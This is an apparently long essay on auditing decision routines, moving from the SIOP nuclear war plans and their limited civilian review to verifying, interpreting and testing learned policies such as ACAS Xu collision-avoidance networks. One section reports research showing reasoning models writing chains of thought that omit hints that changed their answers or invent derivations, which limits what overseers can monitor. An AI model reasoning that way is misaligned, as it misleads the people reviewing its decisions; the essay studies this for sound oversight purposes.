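President Kennedy received his briefing on September 13, 1961, when a war over Berlin seemed possible. The text of the briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), mainly explains how the plan worked. Kennedy heard that planners had cut more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations, which 1,060 aiming points would cover, and that the first aircraft would bomb corridors through the air defenses so that later ones could reach deeper targets.

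He also heard that the plan had 14 options. Each was defined only by the amount of preparation time. With no notice, 1,004 bombers and missiles could leave with 1,685 weapons. With 14 hours or more, 2,244 could leave with 3,267 weapons. More time meant more targets from the same list and more weapons on each. The president could hold back strikes on Eastern Europe, apart from those on air defenses, and could in principle order the force to spare cities. But the briefers warned him that leaving out any part would bring "grave risks", and that there was no effective way to rework the plan quickly once the order had gone out, much as German generals had told the Kaiser about their own plan in 1914.

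The briefing text has no estimate of how many people the whole plan would kill, though one may have been on the charts that censors removed. The text's only indication of the toll is that even an attack limited to military targets would cause "many millions" of casualties. The Joint Chiefs had had an estimate of 108 million deaths for the whole plan since June.

Other records show how little of the plan reached the White House on paper. Five days after the briefing, the Air Force chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, objected to a paper on future nuclear forces that the defense secretary was preparing for Kennedy. LeMay (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, wrote that the Joint Chiefs wanted the sections containing war plans removed and had agreed that they should "not be forwarded to the President." After Kennedy was briefed on SIOP-63 in September 1962, the chairman of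 the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, sent over a book of the material. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Lemnitzer suggested that the Pentagon's war room keep the book whenever the president was not using it, since a messenger could bring it within minutes. Keeping it there made updates easier, but the president would have to ask for the book each time he wanted to read about the plan.

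### Kaysen's memorandum and Lemnitzer's answer

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist, finished his memorandum on September 5, 1961, after about a month at the White House, where he also had several other subjects to handle. He seems to have worked mainly from the Joint Chiefs' papers, not from the plan itself. He counted 16 options, not 14, and saw that they were not alternative strategies. He also noticed that one paper gave the force as both 2,258 and 2,338 vehicles, with no explanation for the difference.

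SIOP-62 was, in his words, "an extremely blunt instrument", and he traced its rigidity to the planners' beliefs. They expected the Soviets to attack American cities whatever the United States did, so they saw no reason to spare Soviet ones. They thought of victory as losing a smaller share of people and industry than the enemy. They also feared that a surprise attack would cut commanders off from their forces, and thought it better for surviving crews to know only one plan. Kaysen objected that nobody had seriously considered whether American targeting might influence Soviet targeting. None of this reasoning appears on a timing sheet, so a reader who wants to know why a plan takes the form it does has to ask the people who wrote it.

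Kaysen's most original finding was about false alarms. If one sent up the alert force, a third of all the vehicles, the aircraft would take about six hours to reach the line where crews needed a further order to go on. By then another 22 percent would also have launched, so more than half the force would be in the air or on its way back. After landing, these aircraft would need about eight hours before they could launch again. For a time, the United States would have less than half its force ready, with targets that made sense only if the first wave had already struck. He feared that commanders who knew this would be slow to accept that an alarm was false once the force had launched.

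He found that flaw, which no single sheet contained, by choosing an awkward event and following the whole force through it hour by hour. Anyone who has to judge a written routine can use the same method.

Kaysen was less convincing when he proposed a replacement, a surprise attack in which some 41 bombers would fly in at low altitude and strike 88 aiming points, the bases of the Soviet long-range force. He estimated that it would kill between 500,000 and a million people. He admitted that key assumptions, such as the share of bombers lost on the way, were arbitrary, and that even a few Soviet weapons reaching American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people.

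On September 19, six days after Kennedy's full briefing, his military adviser, General Maxwell Taylor, condensed the memorandum for him and drew up basic questions for the president to ask Power. Taylor sent the questions on in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*. One was whether the president was right to assume that he could stop the attack at any time if the enemy surrendered. Another was whether anyone could keep further weapons from falling on a target that the first had already destroyed.

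Power met Kennedy the next day. The notes in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy* contain no answers to these questions. They show Power asking for new spy flights over the Soviet Union and warning of a surprise attack. Lemnitzer replied in writing on October 11, calling SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence" and arguing that more flexibility would have to wait for forces that could survive an attack. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, could not establish whether Kennedy learned of the reply.

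### New options and ignored guidance

The criticism affected the next plan's instructions. Alain Enthoven, one of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's civilian analysts, drafted much of the guidance for SIOP-63, which sorted the targets into three tasks. Task I covered enemy nuclear forces, Task II other military targets outside cities, and Task III military targets inside cities along with critical industry and government centers. The plan combined these tasks into five options, so a president could, for example, attack nuclear forces and hold back the weapons meant for cities.

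The guidance also required planners to favor the fifth option, which was to carry out all three tasks, when the options competed for the same forces. The plan was therefore shaped around the all-out attack, at the expense of the smaller ones. To reduce fallout, the planners lowered yields and raised the height of explosions, but they still exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits in some places. The Chiefs approved the plan anyway and asked them to keep trying to meet the limits.

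McNamara went to Omaha for his briefing on June 20, 1962. The day before, Enthoven and a colleague had advised him that he would not need to disapprove the plan, since the staff had followed the guidance, which Enthoven himself had largely drafted. After the briefing, McNamara asked for tables showing the weapons, expected damage and casualty rates under each option, and wanted the estimates by October 1. SIOP-63 went into effect on August 1, two months before the estimates were due.

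In 1971, the US nuclear war plan still had its basic shape from 1962. Its smallest attack option required about 3,200 weapons and its largest about 4,200 (Burr, 2005, *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options*). A president who chose the smallest would still have used about three-quarters as many weapons as one who chose the largest.

President Nixon and his national security assistant, Henry Kissinger, had their first briefing on the plan in January 1969, and its attack options startled them. When Kissinger visited Omaha in March 1970, SAC's commander reported to Washington that his staff had "deliberately not gone into" certain aspects of the plan. An aide wrote to Kissinger in early 1973 that the subject had been out of the president's control for too long. In January 1974 Nixon signed a directive ordering a wide range of limited options, and that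 April Defense Secretary James Schlesinger issued guidance to carry it out. The guidance was detailed on large attacks but vague on limited ones. The next plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976, seven years after the briefing and after Nixon had left office.

Presidents Carter and Reagan also issued guidance that included limited attacks and the ability to spare cities. According to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020), the Omaha staff developed its plans without reference to this guidance. No civilians checked the staff's work. Pentagon civilians gained some control in the mid-1980s, but a thorough civilian review came only after the Cold War.

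The relevant documents remain classified, so outsiders cannot tell how far the planners ignored the guidance and how far they found it impossible to carry out. Burr has also written that limited options became available in the late 1970s and early 1980s. This is compatible with the guidance not being carried out if the staff wrote some such options but did not base them on what the presidents had asked for.

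### The 1991 review and Butler's 12,500 targets

By 1991 a small team of senior civilian officials in the Pentagon had spent two years reviewing the target list, with little involvement by the White House, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*. Military leaders had asked for the review. The team deleted well over 1,000 of about 8,500 targets, perhaps more than 2,000. Roughly 1,000 of the deleted targets were in Eastern Europe, including steel mills in Bulgaria and tank factories in Czechoslovakia, countries that Washington no longer regarded as enemies. Others were reserve airstrips and unmanned command posts in the Soviet Union that had always been doubtful targets. The team also challenged rules that assigned four or more weapons to a single underground command center.

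General Lee Butler became SAC's commander in January 1991, which also made him director of the planning staff. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he recalled that in almost thirty years of service he had never had access to the whole plan, even in Washington jobs where he helped set the policy that was supposed to direct it. He went down to the targeting room, learned that the plan contained 12,500 targets, and decided to examine every one in detail, which took him three years.

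Over three years of five-day weeks, or 780 working days, 12,500 targets come to 16 a day. At half an hour each, 16 targets would fill an eight-hour day and leave no time to command the bombers and missiles. At ten minutes each, they would take two hours and forty minutes a day. Butler's staff must have prepared most of the material, and even so he probably gave many targets only a few minutes. The newspaper's total of 8,500, which may rest on a different way of counting, would still mean 11 a day. The plan Kennedy heard about was much smaller, but at Butler's pace its 3,729 installations would have taken about 11 months, and that plan was in force for only 16 months.

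Butler also said that three months were enough to convince him that this was "the most grotesque and irresponsible war plan" ever devised, except perhaps its Soviet counterpart. If he reviewed targets at an even pace, he had seen about 1,000 by then, a twelfth of the total. An overseer with less time could learn a good deal from a random sample. If one target in ten had no good reason to be on the list, a sample of 50 would have more than a 99% chance of including at least one such target (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995). Sampling would not have revealed Kaysen's false-alarm problem, because that came from how the parts of the plan worked together.

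### What kept people from reading the plan

Several obstacles kept leaders from reading the SIOP, and most had little to do with its being a written document. Secrecy was the most obvious. In 1961 the Navy ran a war game to test SIOP-62 with the help of civilian organizations. Power complained that this might have compromised the plan, halted his own staff's hand-played games and had the game material destroyed. The Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from games of current plans. The plan contained things worth hiding, such as bomber tactics and the weaknesses of American forces, but a learned targeting system would be just as secret for the same reasons.

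The staff worked in Nebraska, far from the officials who wrote its guidance, and Burr thinks this distance made the lack of dialogue worse. Distance was the easiest obstacle to overcome, and the Joint Chiefs partly overcame it for themselves by posting a liaison group to the staff.

Deference was harder to overcome. No president or defense secretary is on record as insisting on seeing the plan itself before approving it. McNamara accepted SIOP-63 after a partial presentation. When Kissinger pressed for reform of the SIOP at a meeting in July 1970, Nixon showed little enthusiasm for ordering a study. A leader who challenges a general's confident briefing risks seeming ignorant or rude, however the routine is recorded.

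Size and the need for expertise are closer to being inherent problems of written plans. One person can read a page of rules of engagement in a few minutes but cannot master thousands of linked instructions, even when each is clear. This was a bigger problem for the president than for the crews, since each crew needed only its own sheet. A written plan also states only what people are to do. Somebody has to calculate what will happen when they do it, and that calculation can be wrong in ways the text does not reveal.

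The SIOP's calculations counted damage from blast but not from fire or radiation. In 1961 the Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands all asked for a change, because counting every effect would have reduced the number of weapons needed. The 1974 guidance still relied on blast, and Butler found the same omission in the 1990s. The defect lasted some thirty years although many people with access to the plan knew about it, so having more people read the plan would not have been enough to fix it.

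Butler showed that a determined person with clearance, time and a staff to do the arithmetic could still read the SIOP. Clearance and time would not be enough to read a neural network's weights, because no line in them corresponds to a target.

### The planners' defense

Some of the planners' arguments for what they did were good. Lemnitzer (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, argued that after an all-out Soviet attack, with communications and headquarters wrecked, the survivors would need a simple response. He thought that more options would add confusion at the worst possible moment, and that a plan should not exceed people's capacity to carry it out. Power's deputy, Vice Admiral Parker, doubted that communications would survive a nuclear attack. A later Pentagon study for Nixon's staff, written by people with no stake in the 1961 plan, similarly found that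 American command centers could not run a limited nuclear war.

They also pointed out that the parts of the plan depended on one another. Later bombers relied on earlier strikes to clear a path, so a president who removed some targets might send other crews to their deaths. Weapons left on the ground might not survive to be used later. Sparing cities might achieve less than civilians hoped, because the Soviets might not have been able to tell a limited attack from a total one. About 800 of the 1,000 aiming points were military, but many lay near cities.

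Finally, the planners could say that they had followed their guidance. Kistiakowsky agreed that they had in 1960, and so did McNamara's analysts in 1962. This is a fair defense of the early plans, when the guidance called for enormous destruction, but a poor one for the years when, according to Burr, the staff did not work from Carter's and Reagan's guidance.

The need for simplicity explains why the plan had few options, but not why the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep details from the president or why a commander left things out of a briefing for Kissinger. A president who could not change the plan during a war had all the more reason to read it beforehand.

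### What reading changed, and review today

Kaysen's reading of the plan in 1961 helped produce new options, but what an attack would have done changed little. Thirty years later, a reading of the plan was followed by large cuts. By Butler's account, the number of targets fell 76 percent, from 12,500 to 3,000, by the time he left, and he had recommended taking the bombers off alert, which the president did.

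The target list would have shrunk under any commander, even one who had not read the plan, because the Cold War was ending. Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe, budgets were falling, and officials expected an arms treaty to cut American long-range weapons from about 12,000 to 9,000. Still, a smaller arsenal does not by itself show which targets are pointless, and the unmanned command posts had been just as pointless ten years earlier. Butler also had authority over the people who wrote the plan, which Kistiakowsky and Kaysen lacked, so he could have a target removed when he thought it made no sense.

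Much less is public about how anyone reviews the plans now. The SIOP name disappeared in 2003, and its successor was called OPLAN 8044. In 2013 and 2024 the Pentagon published summaries of new presidential guidance on using nuclear weapons. The summaries describe what presidents have asked for, which was also on record under Carter and Reagan. A legislator's aide with the right clearance would learn more by asking who outside the planning staff last examined individual targets, how many they examined, and whether they could have any removed. The answers do not appear to be public for any year since Butler retired in 1994.

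## Inspecting a learned policy

An auditor who asks to inspect a learned policy can expect to receive its weights, training data and logs, and perhaps access to the running system, which returns an output for any input. None of this is a list of instructions to go through line by line, as General Butler went through his targets.

An auditor can seldom trace a particular behavior to a particular weight. The patrol-boat device had only two weights, so simple arithmetic showed that it would challenge distant airliners. Even a small neural network has thousands, and most of them affect the response to almost every input. Training data show what people labeled or rewarded. An auditor can look for gaps in them, such as a set of vehicle photographs with no tractors, but cannot tell from the data how the network will respond to a tractor. Logs cover only situations that have already occurred, and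 most of those were not crises.

Auditors can learn more from this material by proving mathematical properties of the network, studying its internal workings, reading the reasoning a language model writes, or querying the system at scale. Aircraft collision avoidance is a good case for comparing these methods with ordinary reading, because engineers have written one version of the routine as rules and trained neural networks to carry out another.

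### TCAS and its pseudocode

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks imminent, instructs them to climb, descend or hold level. Its technical standard gives the logic in pseudocode, structured text halfway between English and a computer program.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of the TCAS logic. TCAS projects the paths of both aircraft forward in straight lines. If they would pass too close too soon, it calculates how much vertical distance a standard climb and a standard descent would each leave, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and chooses the direction that leaves more. It then picks the gentlest instruction in that direction that keeps the aircraft a required minimum vertical distance apart, for example 400 feet.

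A reader can work through a simplified case on paper. Two aircraft are flying level and will meet in 25 seconds, with the other aircraft 50 feet above the pilot's. The pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, leaving 20 seconds to move. At 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, the pilot can move 500 feet, ending up 450 feet above the other aircraft by climbing or 550 feet below it by descending. TCAS therefore selects a descent, and 1,500 feet per minute gives enough separation. If the aircraft were only 18 seconds from meeting, the same descent would leave them 375 feet apart, so TCAS would call for 2,500 feet per minute.

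Outsiders can use the text too. NASA researchers turned the logic into a mathematical model in *A TCAS-II Resolution Advisory Detection Algorithm*. A public booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains the changes in version 7.1, such as replacing the spoken instruction "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" with the clearer "Level-Off, Level-Off".

The complete logic is still hard to master. "A small set of people really understand the pseudocode," a specialist named Castle told the Flight Safety Foundation. After the standard for version 7.1 came out in 2008, reviewers found that the pseudocode did not match the accompanying diagrams of the logic in a scenario with more than two aircraft. According to AeroSafety World (2009), this delayed the official orders that would put the standard into effect.

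Reading the rules is also not enough to tell how well they will work in busy airspace. Katz, Moss and colleagues write that any change to the logic can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. TCAS also works badly when people depart from its assumptions. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS, and their aircraft collided with another.

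### From rules to a table to neural networks

In the early 2010s the FAA began supporting a successor, ACAS X. Its engineers wrote a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, rather than rules for choosing maneuvers. They also set penalties, with a large one for a collision and smaller ones for alerting the pilot or reversing an earlier instruction. A computer then worked backward from the moment of collision to calculate the expected penalty for each maneuver in each situation, and the results were stored in a very large table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and selects the maneuver with the lowest expected penalty.

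The table is neither hand-coded nor learned from examples. Anyone can look up an entry, but people have to work out the reason for it themselves. When engineers plotted part of a simplified table, they found a region with no instruction even though a collision was imminent. Neither climbing nor descending could prevent the collision there, so an alert would have added a penalty without any benefit.

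This routine was harder to read but easier to revise. In a Flight Safety Foundation article, Castle compared adjusting ACAS X to tuning a radio with three knobs. Regulators, however, had more reason to worry. Kochenderfer (2010), who helped develop the approach, saw little difficulty if engineers used the computer's results only as an aid in writing pseudocode, but wrote that certifying the optimized logic itself was a particular concern.

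ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can order turns as well as climbs and descents. Its table for turns covers 120 million situations, each defined by seven quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction and the previous instruction. For each situation, the table scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The resulting 600 million scores take up more than two gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

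Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce a table's scores. With an ordinary training objective, the network chose the same turn as the table only 72 to 74 percent of the time. When they penalized errors that could change which option came first, the two agreed 90 to 94 percent of the time. In simulation the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, so not all of the remaining disagreements are mistakes. But an auditor who reads the table can't assume that the network will choose the same turn.

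The later design has 45 networks, one for each combination of previous instruction and time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each has six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights. Together they have about 600,000 weights and take up less than three megabytes. Printed 500 to a page, the weights would fill 1,200 pages, and someone could read them all and still not know when the aircraft will turn.

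These networks are a research prototype. The industry body RTCA issued a standard for ACAS Xu in December 2020, according to the references in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's logic as large lookup tables, and neural networks as one proposal for shrinking them.

### Proving properties with Reluplex

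Verification means proving that a network's output has some property for every input in a stated range. An auditor can sometimes do this without trying every input. For example, the air-defense battery launched if its learned score, 2*v* − 1.5*r* − 4*f*, was above 1. Suppose an auditor wants to be sure that it never launches at an aircraft that has answered every identification query, is at least ten kilometers away and flies no faster than 300 meters per second. The fastest and closest such aircraft has the highest score, 6 − 1.5 − 4 = 0.5. This is below 1, so this one calculation proves that the battery never launches at any aircraft of that description.

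Neural networks add bends to the formula. Many are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Suppose that training had added one such unit to the battery's score, in the term 2 × max(0, *v* − 2.5), which has no effect below 250 meters per second. The auditor now has to check two cases. Up to 250 meters per second, the highest score is 5 − 1.5 − 4 = −0.5, which is safe. Above that, a friendly aircraft at 300 meters per second and ten kilometers scores 6 + 1 − 1.5 − 4 = 1.5, so the battery would fire on it. The proof fails, but the auditor can show the engineers this aircraft as a specific counterexample.

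Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300, has about 10⁹⁰ possible cases, far too many to check one at a time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that searches for an input that breaks the property. It temporarily allows some ReLUs to have impossible values, repairs them as it goes, and splits the problem into cases only when the repairs keep failing. If the search runs out of possibilities without finding one, the property holds. In practice, the method had to split on only a fraction of the 300 ReLUs.

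The team checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold (low scores are best) | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, failed for 35 |
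| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never chooses "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The network behaves consistently in a given region, for example turning strongly right when an intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 each | Proved for all |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never orders a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
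| 8. With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the network orders either another weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

Of the 171 checks, 130 produced proofs, 36 found a counterexample and 5 ran out of time. Checking property 6 on one network took 50 hours.

In the counterexample to property 8, the network disagreed with the original table, so the team planned to retrain the network. The networks also violated property 2, but the team decided that this behavior was acceptable. The networks strongly favor repeating the previous instruction, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The fault was in the property people had written, and verification alone cannot detect that kind of fault.

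Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools each settled all 186 checks in the competition's ACAS Xu set within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

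Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, but an aircraft can collide after a series of decisions that each looked reasonable. Bak and Tran therefore examined whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They favored the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately and an intruder that flies straight. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to get a finite number of cases, then started from every possible near-collision and worked backward second by second to see whether the networks' instructions could have led to it from a safe distance.

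The search usually found such a path in less than a minute, and the near-collisions also happened when the encounters were replayed without rounding. In one case the intruder was approaching from behind and the network's own aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the network ordered a turn that brought it back. In another, the instruction switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The likely cause is that the network received very different numbers for the same direction, which someone reading the weights would have had almost no chance of spotting.

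Some of the failures are weaker evidence against the networks, since a slow aircraft can't always escape a much faster one, and some may have come from the table that the networks imitate. Bak and Tran also proved that, under narrower conditions, the rounded version of the system never reaches a near-collision. The proof applies when the aircraft using the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes.

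### How large a network verification can handle

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million weights and classifies photographs. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool settled all 18 checks on it. Across the main track, the winner settled 3,164 of 3,373 checks, or 94 percent. Some networks had parts borrowed from transformers, the design behind language models, but the transformers in the image-recognition set had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. On that set, one tool reported proofs for all 200 checks and the overall winner for only 123. The winner's team had proposed the set and removed most cases with a known counterexample, so the set might not expose a tool that claims to prove false properties.

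Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer the organizers marked incorrect. The winner's only error came in a set with deliberately hidden failures. The runner-up made no errors in the main track, though its two developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Building a good verifier evidently takes much less work than it used to.

Verification tools often return "unknown" for large networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that exact verification is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so large-scale verifiers are usually sound but incomplete. Any property a sound verifier proves does hold, but an incomplete one may fail to prove properties that are true.

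Many of these proofs also cover much less than an auditor would like. Each check on the 138-million-weight network starts from one photograph and tests whether small changes to its pixels could change the answer. For a drone's recognition network, such a proof could establish that one photograph of a tractor would still not be classified as an armored vehicle if every pixel were slightly brighter or darker. Proving that the drone will never attack a tractor would require writing down which combinations of pixels are tractors, which nobody can do. With ACAS Xu, an auditor can describe "near and approaching from the left" with ranges for five numbers and prove something about every such situation.

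### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a network reaches its output. They often record the values inside the network while it processes many inputs, and look for a pattern that appears whenever some concept is present, such as a tracked vehicle. They then change that pattern and see whether the output changes. Finding the pattern shows that the network has the information, and a change in the output shows that the network uses it.

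For the drone, such a study might show that marks in the mud raise the "armored vehicle" score almost as much as the vehicle's shape does. A program office could then retrain the network on photographs of tractors in muddy fields, and it would know what to look for in tests. But finding one mechanism does not rule out others, and a mechanism that explains the score for one photograph may not explain the score for the next.

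*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to close part of this second gap by extending findings about a single input to all nearby inputs. It tested whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, would still predict the same next word if the numbers representing the text shifted by up to 0.002. The method could guarantee this for 40 percent of 50 samples. A smaller safety margin raised the figure to 54 percent, but some of the guarantees were then wrong. Replacing a word usually changes the numbers by far more than 0.002, so even the successful guarantees cover little beyond the original text. Current language models are also much larger than GPT-2. An auditor can use interpretability to identify possible failures, but should not rely on it to approve a system.

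### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A staff that uses one to summarize intelligence or compare courses of action can read this reasoning, whereas a missile's recognition network provides no such text. The chain of thought may not accurately record what caused the answer, even though it resembles an explanation an officer would give.

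Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer by putting a hint in the question, such as a note that an expert favors option B. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models trained to reason acknowledged the hint in less than 20 percent of the answers it changed.

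The omissions can be hard to detect because the text often seems convincing. According to the 2026 survey *Opening the Black Box*, models often invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer. They also sometimes make an error in the written steps and correct it internally, so the final answer is right but does not follow from the text.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier findings that models trained to reason are substantially more faithful than others, meaning that their explanations more often match the causes of their answers. That comparison covered three reasoning models and only hints that invited the model to agree with someone. The paper separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how easily an overseer can catch a problem by reading the text. A model can seem faithful but still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors, and this varies sharply between model families.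 An auditor therefore can't assume that a good result for one supplier's model will hold for another's.

Some researchers now compare a model's written reasoning with the computation behind it. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate a model's internal state into words at each step of its reasoning and train a classifier to recognize when the reasoning is becoming unfaithful to that computation. They found that the method carried over to other datasets and kinds of model. But the classifier is itself a learned policy, so an auditor would need evidence that it works on the model being audited.

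Written reasoning is still worth reading, because bad signs in it mean more than good ones. The staff learns something important if a model writes that it is recommending a strike because the commander seems to want one, but much less if it gives only sound military reasons. People's explanations have the same weakness, and the SIOP's timing sheets also left out the beliefs that shaped them. But the staff can ask a model a question with a hint, then ask again without the hint or any memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with an officer.

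### Millions of queries and exact replay

The best argument that learned policies are easier to inspect than people is that an auditor can repeat a question. A staff gets tired, remembers earlier questions and can rehearse its answers. An auditor can query a learned policy millions of times, change one detail at a time, and later replay any decision from the logged inputs. Butler needed three years to review one plan, whereas Bak and Tran ran 300 million simulated encounters to compare random testing with their own method.

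For a policy with few inputs, queries can amount to a proof of how it behaves. If engineers round the inputs before the network receives them, the number of possible combinations is finite, and a computer can run them all. Bak and Tran point out that this works for a network of any size or design, because nobody has to analyze its internal workings. The rounded network behaves like a large table and usually performs slightly worse. A program office that wants to be able to inspect a policy could require rounding from the start.

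The argument is weaker when there are many possible inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten items. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a method that only queries a model may, in the worst case, have to try every input to guarantee anything. Even in collision avoidance, a much smaller problem, random sampling missed important cases. In 150 million of the simulations, with both aircraft at the same altitude, the fastest aircraft that the collision-avoidance networks failed to protect was flying at 452 feet per second. Bak and Tran's backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second.

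Hand-coded systems also have this advantage. Investigators of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns could in principle have rerun the coded classifier on recorded radar data, first with a working transponder on the Tornado and then without one. TCAS allows the same kind of replay, and people can also read its rules.

Exact replay also requires care because different software or hardware may round numbers differently, which matters when an input is close to the point where the output changes. The competition's organizers therefore fixed the software versions used to check counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues say that borderline cases still have no answer that holds for every implementation. If a policy chooses partly at random, the auditor also needs the random numbers it used.

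When a language model runs on a supplier's computers, the auditor may not know what to replay. *Sable* (2026) points out that the customer receives only text, and can't tell which model produced it or whether the supplier used a cheaper, less precise copy of the weights. The paper develops a cryptographic proof that a given answer came from a given set of weights, input and random numbers. An earlier system produced such proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights in less than 15 minutes per answer, which is fast enough for an inquiry but too slow for a crisis. A force without such proofs can still require by contract that the supplier keep each version's weights and software, and log the inputs and random numbers behind each answer.

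## Testing a routine before the crisis

Reading a plan or querying a network often doesn't show what it will do in a given situation, and then somebody has to run it and watch. People tend to overestimate what a long string of successes proves. How much it proves depends on the number of trials and how closely they resembled the situations in which the force will use the routine.

### What 300 clean trials prove

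Suppose testers send 300 friendly aircraft, one at a time, past the battery that defends the air base, and it never fires on one. If its true failure rate is *p*, it passes one trial with probability 1 − *p* and *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A battery with a 2 percent failure rate would have about a 0.2 percent chance of passing all 300 trials (0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002), and one with a 1 percent failure rate would have about a 4.9 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Statisticians conventionally reject any failure rate that would make the observed record less than 5 percent likely, so they can say with 95 percent confidence that the battery's failure rate is no higher than 1 percent.

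The limit for any number of trials comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for more than 30 trials. The paper was for surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from new endoscopic operations.

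The table applies the rule to a battery that goes on to assess 10,000 friendly tracks.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Errors that rate would cause in 10,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 0.05, or about a 1 in 20 chance of any error |

At 100 flights a day, 600,000 trials would take more than 16 years.

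If a routine makes no errors in 300 trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is about 1 percent, but the true rate is probably lower. Someone who initially considered every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely should now expect about 33 errors in 10,000 tracks. Another standard neutral assumption gives about 17. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that neutral assumptions can conflict in this way, and that using the 95 percent limit in later calculations as a precaution can backfire. It recommends using everything known before the trials began. An engineer who has read and understood a coded rule may know a great deal about it before testing. Much less is known in advance about a large neural network, so more of the evidence has to come from trials.

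Testers also have to count each kind of failure separately. If 150 of the 300 tracks were friendly and 150 were hostile, the battery could still fire on 2 percent of friendly aircraft and ignore 2 percent of hostile ones.

### Why trials differ from crises

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. Testers can easily run trials that aren't independent without noticing. For example, playing one recorded track to a frozen network 300 times amounts to a single trial, unless the network chooses partly at random.

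The mix of test situations is harder to get right. Suppose that 285 of the 300 tracks came from ordinary peacetime traffic and only 15 resembled wartime traffic, with damaged aircraft, jamming and silent transponders. Only those 15 help estimate the routine's error rate in a war. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but if the routine made no errors on them, the exact calculation gives a 95 percent upper limit of 18 percent on that rate.

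Testers cannot draw a representative sample of wartime traffic, because crises are rare and differ so much in their weapons, geography and politics that nobody can say what a typical one would look like. A failure that would occur once in 10,000 ordinary encounters may also occur constantly if the enemy discovers what causes it, and enemies do things that nobody thought to test.

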